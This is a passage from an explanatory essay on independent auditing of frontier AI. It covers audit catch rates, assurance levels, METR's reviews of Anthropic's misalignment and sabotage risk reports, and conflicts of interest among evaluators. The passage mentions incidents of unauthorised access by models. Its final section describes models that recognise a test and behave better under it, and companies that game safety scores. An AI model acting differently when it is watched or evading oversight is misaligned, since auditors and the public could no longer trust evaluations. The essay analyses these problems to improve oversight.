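| Safe systems that pass | 760 of 800 | 760 of 800 |
| Chance that a system that passed is unsafe | 60 ÷ 820 = 7% | 180 ÷ 940 = 19% |
| Chance that a system that failed is unsafe | 140 ÷ 180 = 78% | 20 ÷ 60 = 33% |

A clean result from the better audit lowers the probability that a system is unsafe from 20% to about 7%, which is useful but doesn't prove the system is safe. One from the worse audit lowers it only to about 19%, so the reader learns almost nothing, even though both audits produce the same certificate. To lower the probability to 1%, an audit would have to catch about 96% of unsafe systems.

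The initial estimate of risk matters as much as the audit. Someone who thinks half of all frontier systems are unsafe would put the risk at 24% after a system passes the better audit, while someone who starts at 2% would put it at 0.6%. People who disagree this much about AI risk will therefore still disagree after a clean result, even if they agree on how good the audit was.

A second audit helps if it uses different methods. If two audits each catch 70% of unsafe systems and make their mistakes independently, passing both reduces the risk that a system is unsafe from 20% to 2.4%. If the second audit repeats the first, the risk stays at 7%, where the first audit left it.

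The catch rate is the hardest number to obtain. Trials with planted problems, like Anthropic's hidden-objective trial, give an estimate, but it may be too high. A planted problem may be easier to find than one that arose by accident, and an auditor anxious to keep a client may search less thoroughly than a team in an experiment.

### Four levels of assurance

An auditor without a catch rate can at least tell readers how thoroughly it looked. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for this purpose. With each higher level, the auditor gets more access and relies less on the company's word.

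| Level | Duration | Main evidence | Example of a conclusion | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, a few internal documents, the company's own statements | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
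| 2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to internals, logs, computing records, interviews across departments | The auditor reproduced the company's tests, and the company followed its release rule for this model | Problems outside the sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, the right to examine anything | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself, compromised chips |
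| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, and want the most advanced developers to reach level 2 soon. In January 2026 they estimated that level 2 would become practical in early to mid-2026. They thought level 3 might follow in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment came soon. Level 4 draws on methods for verifying arms treaties, and they think it might one day be needed to check compliance with an agreement on AI between the United States and China.

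The scheme's example conclusions are probably its most useful part, because they get stronger only as the evidence does. At level 1 the auditor reports how long it looked, what access it had and what it did not find, but does not call the system safe. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other industries would not count such limited work as an audit.

The levels don't come with probabilities, so nobody can use them in Bayes' theorem. Real work also doesn't always match a level exactly. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic resembled level 2 in length and access to staff. But level 2 also requires the auditor to rerun a sample of the company's tests, and METR could not try the unreleased models.

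### Agreeing with a conclusion but not the argument

In May, METR had accepted Anthropic's conclusion about automated research but not the evidence for it. Its review of misalignment risk, published on 20 October 2026, reached a similar result. Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low for its models of 15 July, up from "very low" in its February report. Jurkovic and colleagues, who reviewed this claim for METR, agreed with it as their best guess. But they called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

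They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The two judgements are consistent. Passengers in a car that can't go faster than 20 km/h are fairly safe even if the mechanic's report on the brakes is poor. METR's view came mostly from its prior beliefs about the models' abilities. If Anthropic's methods would produce a reassuring answer whether the risk was low or high, that answer should hardly change anyone's mind, much like a pass from the audit that catches 10%.

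Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. METR said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents.

That was sensible evidence to use, but it proved less complete than it looked. The fourth incident that Anthropic discovered in August dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. It happened during testing rather than in public use, so METR's statement may well have been accurate. Still, neither METR nor Anthropic knew in March that the incident had happened, and how much a lack of known incidents proves depends on how thoroughly someone has searched for them.

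A newspaper could fairly summarise the October review as "METR agrees that risk is low", and most readers would take this as an endorsement of Anthropic's safety work and miss how quickly the agreement could go out of date. The risk may stay low as models improve if a company's safeguards are what keep it low, but each improvement weakens the conclusion if the models are just not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also found, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. METR may therefore struggle to tell when the reason for its agreement no longer holds.

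### Ninety-seven days

Some audits cover a single date and others cover a period. Company accounts do both, since the balance sheet shows what the company owned on the last day of the year and the profit figure covers all twelve months. Similarly, a Type 1 SOC 2 report covers a single date, while a Type 2 report covers a period. An audit over a period is better at catching a safeguard that works only on some days, but it doesn't cover what happens after the period ends.

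METR's Frontier Risk Report covered 16 February to 16 March 2026 and came out on 19 May, 64 days after that period ended. Anthropic's August risk report has a single coverage date, 15 July, and METR published its review of the misalignment section 97 days after that date.

| Date in 2026 | Days after coverage date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 15 July | 0 | Coverage date of the risk report |
| 30 July | 15 | Anthropic discloses three incidents of unauthorised access |
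| 14 August | 30 | SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) covers the risk report |
| 1 September | 48 | METR publishes its check of a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1 |
| 9 September | 56 | Anthropic publishes its assessment of the incidents, including the fourth |
| 20 October | 97 | METR publishes its review of the misalignment section |

The review's conclusion covered the models of 15 July, so later changes did not make it false. But anyone reading it on 20 October wanted to know about the models of that day, some of which did not exist on 15 July. METR later estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before late 2025. If that is right, the 97 days between those dates brought about as much progress as 194 days at the earlier pace.

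A delay of this length matters more for an AI product than for a factory's fire exits, which stay in place. The product can change even when the model's weights do not. For example, a chatbot's mistakes can do far more damage once the developer connects it to a web browser, an email account and a customer's payment system. An audit can also go out of date when outsiders learn something new, such as a way around the safeguards.

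Small chances of change add up quickly. If each week brings a 5% chance of a change that makes the audit misleading, the chance that the result still holds after 14 weeks is 0.95^14, or about 49%. The 5% is invented, but anyone who thinks it is too high would have to explain why a frontier developer changes so little.

Even the document under review may change. Anthropic sent METR two versions of its Opus 4.6 sabotage report, one dated 11 February and one that METR received on 3 March, and METR wrote a separate review of each. METR also promised a further update if the public version differed in ways that affected its opinion.

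A company can try to extend an assessment by stating in advance which future models it covers. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would also apply to later models within a specified scope. Defining a scope avoids repeating the whole assessment for every small update, but it works only if the limits are measurable and someone other than the developer decides when a new model has crossed them.

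Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit report name the model version, the safeguards and the ways customers can use the system, and that the certification weaken automatically if any of these changes materially. Accountants have thresholds for when an error is large enough to be material, but AI auditors have not yet agreed on how much a model must improve before it needs a new audit.

### Proving that the model is the same

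Conditions about the model version are useful only if someone can check which version is running. An auditor inside the company can calculate a digital fingerprint of the files it tested and compare it with the files on the servers. Customers can't do this, because they see only the model's answers. An easier but less exact method is to ask the audited and deployed models the same questions many times and compare the patterns in their answers. This should expose a switch to a very different model, but it could miss a small but dangerous modification.

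Cryptography offers a stronger check. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which produces a mathematical proof that an answer came from a particular model. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short string of characters that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. When a customer sends a prompt, the developer returns the answer with a proof that the committed model produced it, and the customer's software can check that proof. The proof is a zkSNARK, a type that is short, quick to check and reveals nothing about the secret data behind it, in this case the weights.

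The aim is to catch a routing service that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, or an attacker who alters the answer on its way to the customer. For audits, the auditor also has to publish the commitment of the model it tested, so that customers can check whether it matches the commitment of the model that produced their answers.

FlashProve is still too expensive for everyday use. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. If costs rise in proportion, proving an answer that costs one cent to generate would cost about 70 to 95 cents. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, quotes a description of it as "intermediate progress", which seems about right.

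Random checks could make such proofs practical much sooner. If the developer had to prove only one in every thousand answers, chosen at random after it had sent them, the overhead would fall to between 7% and 10%. If the developer had used another model for 1% of its answers, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, by the same calculation as before. The developer would have to keep the records needed to produce a proof later, and the auditor would have to treat a missing proof as a failure.

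Even a perfect proof of identity shows only that the audited model wrote the answer. It can't make up for poor tests, and by itself it doesn't reveal what other models the company is running internally.

### The price of auditing all the time

The obvious remedy for audit results that go out of date is to keep auditing. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. Continuous auditing at levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. Companies that spend billions on computing can afford this, but smaller developers may not be able to.

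Skilled people are probably scarcer than money. METR's study of AI research at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks and mainly investigated one question. Repeating it after each of six major releases a year would occupy more than three people full-time. Doing the same at four companies would take about 14 people, not counting any work on biological weapons or computer security.

Continuous testing also produces more false alarms. If a safe system passes a check 95% of the time, it will fail a weekly check two or three times a year by chance, and a daily check about 18 times. The auditor can investigate each alarm, which takes staff time, or make the check less sensitive, which lets more real problems through. Automated monitoring reduces the labour, but the auditor still faces this trade-off.

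Auditing everything continuously would be wasteful. Brundage and colleagues suggest matching how often something is audited to how fast it changes. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as governance and safety culture once or twice a year, with extra reviews after a major release, a training run or a serious incident. Software would continuously monitor the parts that can change overnight, such as the deployed model's behaviour.

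This seems a sensible compromise, though it depends on the company reporting new models and incidents promptly, and Anthropic took seven months to find the January incident. The easiest improvement is for auditors to write an expiry condition into each conclusion. In the October review, METR could have said that its agreement would lapse once Anthropic began using a model clearly more capable than Model 2, the strongest it had on 15 July.

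## Independence: who chooses and pays the auditor

Even a carefully worded conclusion with an expiry date can be biased in the company's favour. The fifth premise of the case for audits is that the auditor reports truthfully, even when the audited company pays the bill or controls future access. The best evidence on this comes from polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that auditors whom the factories chose and paid often reported false readings. Changing how the auditors were chosen, paid and checked removed about 80% of the false reports.

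Accountants distinguish independence in fact from independence in appearance. An auditor is independent in fact if its interests and ties do not influence its findings, and independent in appearance if a reasonable, informed outsider would see no reason to suspect that they do. A scrupulous auditor married to the client's finance director may be independent in fact but not in appearance. If an auditor secretly hopes for a job with the client, outsiders may see no reason to doubt its findings even though that hope has influenced them. Readers of an audit can observe only the appearance of independence, so they have to rely on it.

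METR applies a similar test. Staff write down each potential conflict of interest in full, then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read it would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Joe Bak-Coleman, a critic of METR and its peers, quotes the test in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026).

### Four routes to capture

Auditor capture is the state in which an auditor serves the audited company's interests instead of those of the people relying on the report. Four ordinary pressures can produce it:

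- Fees and repeat business. The company chooses the auditor, and a harsh report may send next year's contract to a milder rival.
- Consulting. An auditor that also sells the company advice has a second income to lose, and may end up checking work that its own colleagues designed.
- Social ties. The auditor's staff and the company's staff may be friends, spouses, former colleagues or future ones.
- Access. If the auditor needs the company's permission to see anything, a harsh report may be its last.

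None of these requires a bribe, or even a conscious decision. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Dependence on access can affect even an evaluator that takes no money and has no friends at the company. Its staff may soften a sentence because losing access would leave them unable to warn the public about next year's model.

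### Enron and Brumadinho

The energy company Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001, after using partnerships to hide debts and inflate profits. A month earlier it had cut its reported profits for 1997 to 2000 by nearly $600 million. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, had given the accounts a clean opinion in each of those years. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, including consulting. In February 2001, when Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, they thought its fees could reach $100 million a year.

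Andersen also had strong social ties to Enron. Its staff had permanent offices in Enron's building, and Enron's chief accounting officer had come from Andersen. When a partner in Andersen's internal standards group objected to some of Enron's accounting, Enron complained about him, and Andersen stopped him from advising on the account.

A ban on consulting would have removed the fees people often blame, but Andersen would still have had $25 million a year from Enron to protect. A rule limiting financial dependence might not have helped either, because Enron supplied less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9.3 billion. The Houston partner who ran the account depended on Enron far more than the firm did.

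The collapse of a dam near Brumadinho, Brazil, shows the pressure of repeat business more plainly. The dam belonged to the mining company Vale and held back waste from an iron-ore mine. The Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, declared it stable in June and September 2018. It collapsed on 25 January 2019, killing 270 people.

TÜV SÜD's engineers had calculated a safety factor of 1.09 for one way the dam could fail. A safety factor is the ratio of a structure's strength to the load on it, so a dam at 1.0 is about to fail. Experts had recommended at least 1.3. In May 2018 one of the engineers wrote to colleagues that Vale would pressure them and ask whether they would sign even if the dam did not pass. According to Brazilian prosecutors, Vale had turned to TÜV SÜD after another engineering firm would not certify the dam. TÜV SÜD denies responsibility for the collapse.

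The auditor in this case had the relevant number and understood what it meant, so better access would not have helped. But Enron and Brumadinho are famous because they ended in disaster, so we can't infer from them how often auditors skew their findings to suit a paying client. Measuring that requires checking many ordinary audits.

### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat has required environmental audits of its more polluting plants since 1996. Each plant chooses and pays its auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator.

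The rules already contained several safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could ban those that filed false reports. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, although proper sampling at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were presumably not taking all the samples.

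The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned 233 of them to new rules and left 240 under the old ones.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, whatever price it negotiated | A central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees ($900) |
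| Who checked the readings | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which re-measured a random 20% without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Bonuses in the second year |

The colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. Late that year the colleges also re-measured a sample of plants under the old rules. The auditors there did not expect this, and the results did not affect their pay.

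The old system turned out to be badly corrupted. Auditors reported that 93% of the plants under the old rules were within the legal limit for suspended particles, a pollutant in smoke, and that 73% were between 75% and 100% of the limit. The re-checks found that 59% of the plants were above it. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings were false reports of compliance. Auditors seem to have preferred figures slightly below the limit because these looked plausible and attracted little attention.

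Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come just from attracting more honest auditors. The improvement was incomplete, since suspiciously many particle readings still fell just under the limit.

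A survey about six months after the last audits found that plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, than the other plants. If pollution followed a bell curve, a drop of that size would move a plant from the middle of the ranking to cleaner than about 58% of the others. The dirtiest plants cut their emissions most. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so these had the most to fear from an honest report. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity at about a tenth of the plants, a threat that few AI companies face.

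### Why nobody knows which change worked

All the plants under the new rules got the whole package, so the experiment can't separate the effects of its parts. A simple calculation shows why the parts might depend on each other. Suppose an auditor cares only about money. It will report a violation honestly if

p × L > q × V

Here V is the future income from the client, and q is the chance that the auditor loses that income by reporting honestly. L is what the auditor would lose if someone exposed a false report, and p is the chance of exposure.

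Suppose the client's future business is worth $3 million to the auditor (V), and a harsh report has a 50% chance of losing it (q). Honesty then costs the auditor $1.5 million on average. If an auditor caught lying loses $10 million (L), and the chance of being caught is 10% (p), lying costs only $1 million on average, so the auditor lies. Choosing auditors at random and paying them from a pool pushes q towards zero, because the client can no longer dismiss the auditor for a harsh report. Re-checks raise p, and accuracy bonuses raise L. With these invented numbers, re-checks that doubled p to 20% would be enough alone, because lying would then cost $2 million on average. The experiment doesn't show whether re-checks alone would be enough for real auditors.

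Duflo and colleagues give reasons to doubt that re-checks, higher fees or random assignment would work as well alone. If plants still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would still win business, which would weaken the effect of re-checks. Without re-checks, a higher fee might just be extra profit, and a plant could add a bribe. If auditors were randomly assigned but paid too little, they could not afford to do the sampling. Some non-experimental evidence suggests that the second-year bonuses helped in their own right.

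The experiment therefore doesn't show that pooled fees work on their own. Duflo and colleagues also warn that their results may not apply to other industries. Frontier AI differs in an important way, because there is no second sample against which to check an evaluator's judgement that catastrophic risk is "low", whereas an engineering college could take a second smoke sample to find out whether the auditor had lied. Re-checks would be easier for narrower findings, such as how often a safeguard blocked a fixed set of requests.

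### Returning auditors and supplier-paid audits

Factory labour audits offer less rigorous but much broader evidence. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of supplier factories in many countries. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the buyer of its goods did. They also reported fewer when someone on the audit team had audited the factory before, when the team had less training or experience, and when it was all male.

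The study was observational, so factories that pay for their own audits may differ from the others in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Still, the finding about payment is what we would expect from the Gujarat results. The finding about returning auditors suggests that familiarity makes auditors more lenient or less observant, even though it also teaches them where to look. Payment reform would not fix that. Some violations also went unreported for reasons unrelated to capture, because a poorly trained auditor can be completely independent and still miss a locked door.

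### How AI evaluators are funded

AI evaluators disagree about whether to charge the companies they assess. METR says it takes no funding from frontier AI companies (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). Bot Mutiny reports that METR worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks without payment but accepted free tokens, the units in which AI companies meter and sell the use of their models. METR used them mostly to analyse data.

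The nonprofit Transluce has a less strict rule. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* permits funding from AI developers, including payment for evaluations, provided that Transluce discloses it. As of November 2026, Transluce had carried out no paid evaluations, but in 2025, 32% of its revenue came from donations by Anthropic employees and 6% from donations by OpenAI employees. The donors attached no conditions, but an evaluator that gets almost a third of its income from one company's staff has some reason to stay on good terms with them, and the donors' wealth may depend on how well the company does. Transluce deserves credit for publishing such awkward figures, which few charities do.

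Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair payment, as in other established industries. Donations may not cover audits of every frontier company, and they make evaluators dependent on donors instead. But the system of audited companies paying their auditors failed in Gujarat.

Anthropic's largest arrangement of this kind is with the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes red-teaming models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluation.

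Anthropic will pay for this evaluation directly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that the same announcement calls for the money to come from pooled or government sources, which don't exist yet. Stanciuc also reports that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

A month later, Anthropic published its criteria for evaluators, who should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture can argue that it doesn't depend on Anthropic financially. Even if Anthropic's entire $1 billion went to Accenture, it would add up to $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's roughly $70 billion in annual revenue. Arthur Andersen could have made the same argument about Enron. The people at Faculty who do the work may also depend on the contract much more than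 their parent company does.

Operational dependence is harder to dismiss. Accenture helps other businesses use AI, and a finding that Claude was unsafe could disrupt its own programmers' work and embarrass it with clients to whom it had recommended Claude. On the other hand, a consultancy with many clients has a reputation to protect and understands how companies use these models. An evaluator whose other clients had no stake in Claude would be a better choice, if one with the necessary skills exists.

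### The case against METR

METR avoids the route that Accenture's critics worry about most. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), by the blogger SE Gyges, argues that this is not enough to make METR a meaningful check, for reasons that involve three of the four routes. It appeared in September, four days after Dario Amodei proposed embedding evaluators and compared them to bank supervisors.

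METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the standards for accountants, who could not audit someone they had lived with or dated, would probably exclude METR altogether.

Gyges argues that accepting millions of dollars' worth of tokens from AI companies is hard to distinguish from accepting payment, because tokens are what those companies sell. Gyges also raises METR's links to Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the main charitable funder of AI safety work, whose own main funders Gyges says are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving financed the organisation from which METR split off. METR has mostly cut that tie, but its recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient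 Giving had paid for. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to end up at METR, but admits to having no proof.

Holden Karnofsky, the former chief executive of Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and now works at Anthropic. Fortune (2025) reported that he was working on the company's safety framework, which an outside evaluator would want to judge.

Gyges also objects that METR has about 35 employees to watch a company with thousands, and that Anthropic can make METR leave at any time, which a bank cannot do to its supervisors.

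Some of these points are stronger than others. Free tokens can't pay anyone's salary, and METR could address the objection by buying its own or publishing what the free ones would have cost. The donor argument involves several steps, and nobody has shown that any donor tried to influence a finding. Donors worried about AI might also prefer alarming results, in which case their influence would work against Anthropic. Bak-Coleman anticipates the reply that some billionaire donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles. He answers that he is concerned with the structure of these ties and how independent the arrangement looks to the public, not with any individual's conduct or intentions.

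The social ties and the dependence on access are more serious, because METR can't remove them with a different accounting policy. They affect its independence in appearance however honest its staff are.

### Job offers and marriages

Evaluators have tried to write rules for such conflicts. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations, publishes AEF-1, a standard on the conditions for independent evaluation. In December, in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman checked the standard for loopholes.

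The employment question in AEF-1 covers anyone who works on the evaluation and for the audited company or a direct competitor at the same time. It does not cover people who left such a job last month or are discussing one. By contrast, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous four years. One member of METR's team for the November assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR could still correctly answer "No" to the AEF-1 question. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for the assessment, so readers could learn about the talks, but not from the checklist.

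Another gap in AEF-1 is that it has no express rule against a competitor controlling the evaluator, although it rules out financial control by the company under evaluation. The evaluator must disclose any shares that a competitor holds in it. In November 2026 OpenAI named the start-up Goodfire, in which Anthropic had invested in April 2025, as an embedded assessor. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. A competitor's investment would probably make an evaluator harsher rather than more lenient, which also makes its findings less reliable.

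Marriages can also raise questions about an auditor's independence. METR helped investigate an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. That is a fair reply, but it also matters when talks about the board seat began.

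### Is METR independent in fact?

METR says accurate and impartial assessments are its highest priority, and promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest. Its published findings are better evidence of its independence than these promises. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) says that the February report did not adequately support its own conclusion. In November, after Anthropic publicly placed its research speed-up just under its own threshold, METR replied that the models had plausibly crossed it. Captured auditors in Gujarat, by contrast, reported figures just under the limit.

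This is hard to reconcile with Gyges's claim that METR was never meaningfully independent, but it doesn't settle the matter. In both reviews METR criticised Anthropic's argument but agreed that the risk was low. An honest evaluator would write that if the risk was low, but a slightly captured one might write it even if the risk wasn't. The November finding also wasn't entirely against Anthropic's interests. A company that wants the whole industry to slow down may find it useful to hear that AI progress is speeding up, and investors may like hearing that its models are improving twice as fast as before.

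Nobody in Gujarat could tell the honest reports from the false ones until they were re-checked. No independent team has yet repeated a METR assessment with the same evidence, so outsiders can judge METR's independence in fact only from its conduct, which has been good so far, and from ties that many of them will reasonably dislike.

Working inside the company could change that conduct over time. The mathematician Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that embedded auditors get a badge and a desk, go for drinks with the staff on Friday nights, and find it hard to criticise people who have almost become their friends. Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Short, Toffel and Hugill's finding about returning auditors and the example of Andersen's offices at Enron lend this worry some support. But embedding isn't necessarily a mistake, because an embedded evaluator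 who becomes more lenient may still report more than one who was never allowed in.

Anthropic acknowledged in September that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. It says the evaluators make its accountability "more verifiable" without reducing it. Neither this nor Amodei's promise about unfavourable findings resolves Gyges's point about access, because Anthropic gave the access voluntarily and could withdraw it.

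### Too few outsiders

Many of these ties exist because very few people understand frontier models well, and most of them work or have worked for the companies that build them. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier companies are well suited to evaluating models. Around the time of Amodei's proposal, one Anthropic employee left to join METR, which gave METR inside knowledge of the company but also added to the ties that critics object to.

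Strict rules on past employment would shrink the supply of auditors further. Suppose 100 people outside the companies could do a deep audit, and 60 of them had worked for one of four frontier companies in the past four years, 15 at each. A rule that barred all 60 from auditing any frontier company would leave 40 people for the whole industry. Barring them only from auditing their former employer would leave 85 for each company. The milder rule seems better, as long as the auditors have sold their shares in their former employers. Otherwise, an auditor with shares in OpenAI would gain from giving Anthropic a bad report.

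Bak-Coleman describes how the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology handle conflicts of interest on their panels. A member with ties to a company whose product competes with one under discussion may join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations. An AI audit team could use the same compromise, letting a former Anthropic engineer explain how the company's monitoring works but leaving the conclusion to others.

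### What each remedy would block

| Remedy | Route it mainly blocks | Evidence | Difficulty in frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third party assigns the auditor | Fees and repeat business | Experimental, as part of the Gujarat package | Few qualified auditors to choose from |
| Companies pay into a common pool | Fees and repeat business | Experimental, as part of the same package | A company can leave a voluntary pool |
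| Random re-checks and accuracy bonuses | All four, where someone can measure the truth | Experimental, as part of the same package | Many conclusions are judgements |
| Rotation | Social ties | Correlational, from factory audits | A new team takes months to learn the systems |
| Ban on consulting for the audited company | Consulting | Cases such as Enron | Would exclude some of the largest firms |
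| Cooling-off period between jobs | Social ties and hopes of a job | Little direct evidence | Shrinks an already small workforce |
| Government evaluators | Fees, and access if the law guarantees it | Mixed | Governments struggle to hire specialists |

Only the Gujarat package has experimental support. An AI version could start with a levy on frontier companies proportional to their computing spending. An independent body would use the money to pay evaluators a fixed fee and would decide who audits whom. It would also have a second team repeat a random fifth of the measurable work, which would give readers evidence about METR's accuracy that no disclosure policy can provide. With only three or four capable evaluators, random assignment would often pick one with ties to the company, so the body would need the power to exclude it. The pool would also have to be compulsory, or at least hard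 to leave, so that a company couldn't respond to a bad report by withdrawing its money.

Rotating audit firms is a weaker safeguard than its popularity suggests. Gujarat's old system already limited each firm to three years in a row at the same plant, and it was still corrupt. A firm that must leave one client still wants the next one to hire it, so it still benefits from a reputation for leniency. Rotating individual auditors makes more sense, since Short, Toffel and Hugill found that auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had audited before. An embedded team could replace one of its six members every few months without losing everything it had learned.

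Consulting bans and cooling-off periods are easy to write, and American law imposed versions of both on company auditors after Enron. For AI evaluators, the most urgent conflict of interest is probably a job offer from the company being evaluated. A simple rule would remove people from an evaluation as soon as they start talking to the company about a job, and bar them from joining it for a year after the report comes out. METR would lose some recruits under this rule, because a researcher who hopes to work at Anthropic one day might not want to spend a year at METR first.

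Governments could employ evaluators directly. The evaluators would then no longer depend on fees, but they would still come from the same small community. Government inspectors may also be dishonest or lax. The High Court of Gujarat introduced private audits because people thought the state's own inspections had failed to enforce the pollution limits. Ministers who want their national AI companies to succeed could also put pressure on government evaluators.

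A rival would have no such sympathies. Curi reports that Elon Musk suggested American and Chinese AI companies review each other's models, which some people think unlikely because the competition is so fierce. The American inspectors at Votkinsk were also rivals, but they measured railcars from outside the factory gate. A rival inside an AI company would learn how to build better models, and could exaggerate a danger that no simple measurement could disprove.

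These remedies do least about the auditor's dependence on the company for access. Even if a pool paid METR and a lottery assigned it to Anthropic, the company could still decline its requests or ask it to leave. A contract that guaranteed access for, say, three years, whatever the evaluator published, would help, especially if the company had to disclose publicly any request it refused. A legal right to enter would be stronger, but companies might not always comply. The Gujarat plants had a legal duty to submit audits, under threat of closure, and around 30% of them still failed to file one in each year of the experiment.

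## Gaming: when companies or models behave differently under test

An independent auditor with a guaranteed right of entry can still reach the wrong conclusion if the company or model behaves differently during the audit. The sixth premise of the case for audits is that both behave the same when nobody is watching. Volkswagen violated this premise for years before outsiders noticed. The evidence on AI models is newer and harder to interpret. Some models behave differently when a situation looks like a test, but the change does not always improve their results.

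### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. He was writing about monetary policy, where relationships that governments had observed in the data broke down once they tried to use them to set policy. A target stays informative if the only easy way to hit it is to improve the thing it measures, so the popular version of his claim, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is a little too strong.

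Applied to a safety test, the law comes down to a simple sum:

score = quality + error

An audit score depends on how safely the model behaves in real use, but also on other factors, such as luck or familiarity with the questions. When nobody has a stake in the score, these other factors are mostly random, and a high score usually means a safe model. Once a release depends on the score, a point gained from these factors helps the company as much as a point gained from safer behavior, and it may be much easier to get.

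There are three main ways to get it:

- Choosing favourable results: the company tests many versions, or runs many tests, and reports the luckiest.
- Training towards the test: the model gets better at these particular questions but not at others like them.
- Detecting the test: the product behaves better whenever the conditions look like a test.

Auditors can expose a lucky result by repeating the measurement, and they can use new questions to expose a model that has learned the old ones. Neither method reliably exposes a product that detects when it is being tested, because the product may detect the new test too.

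### How Volkswagen's cars recognised the laboratory

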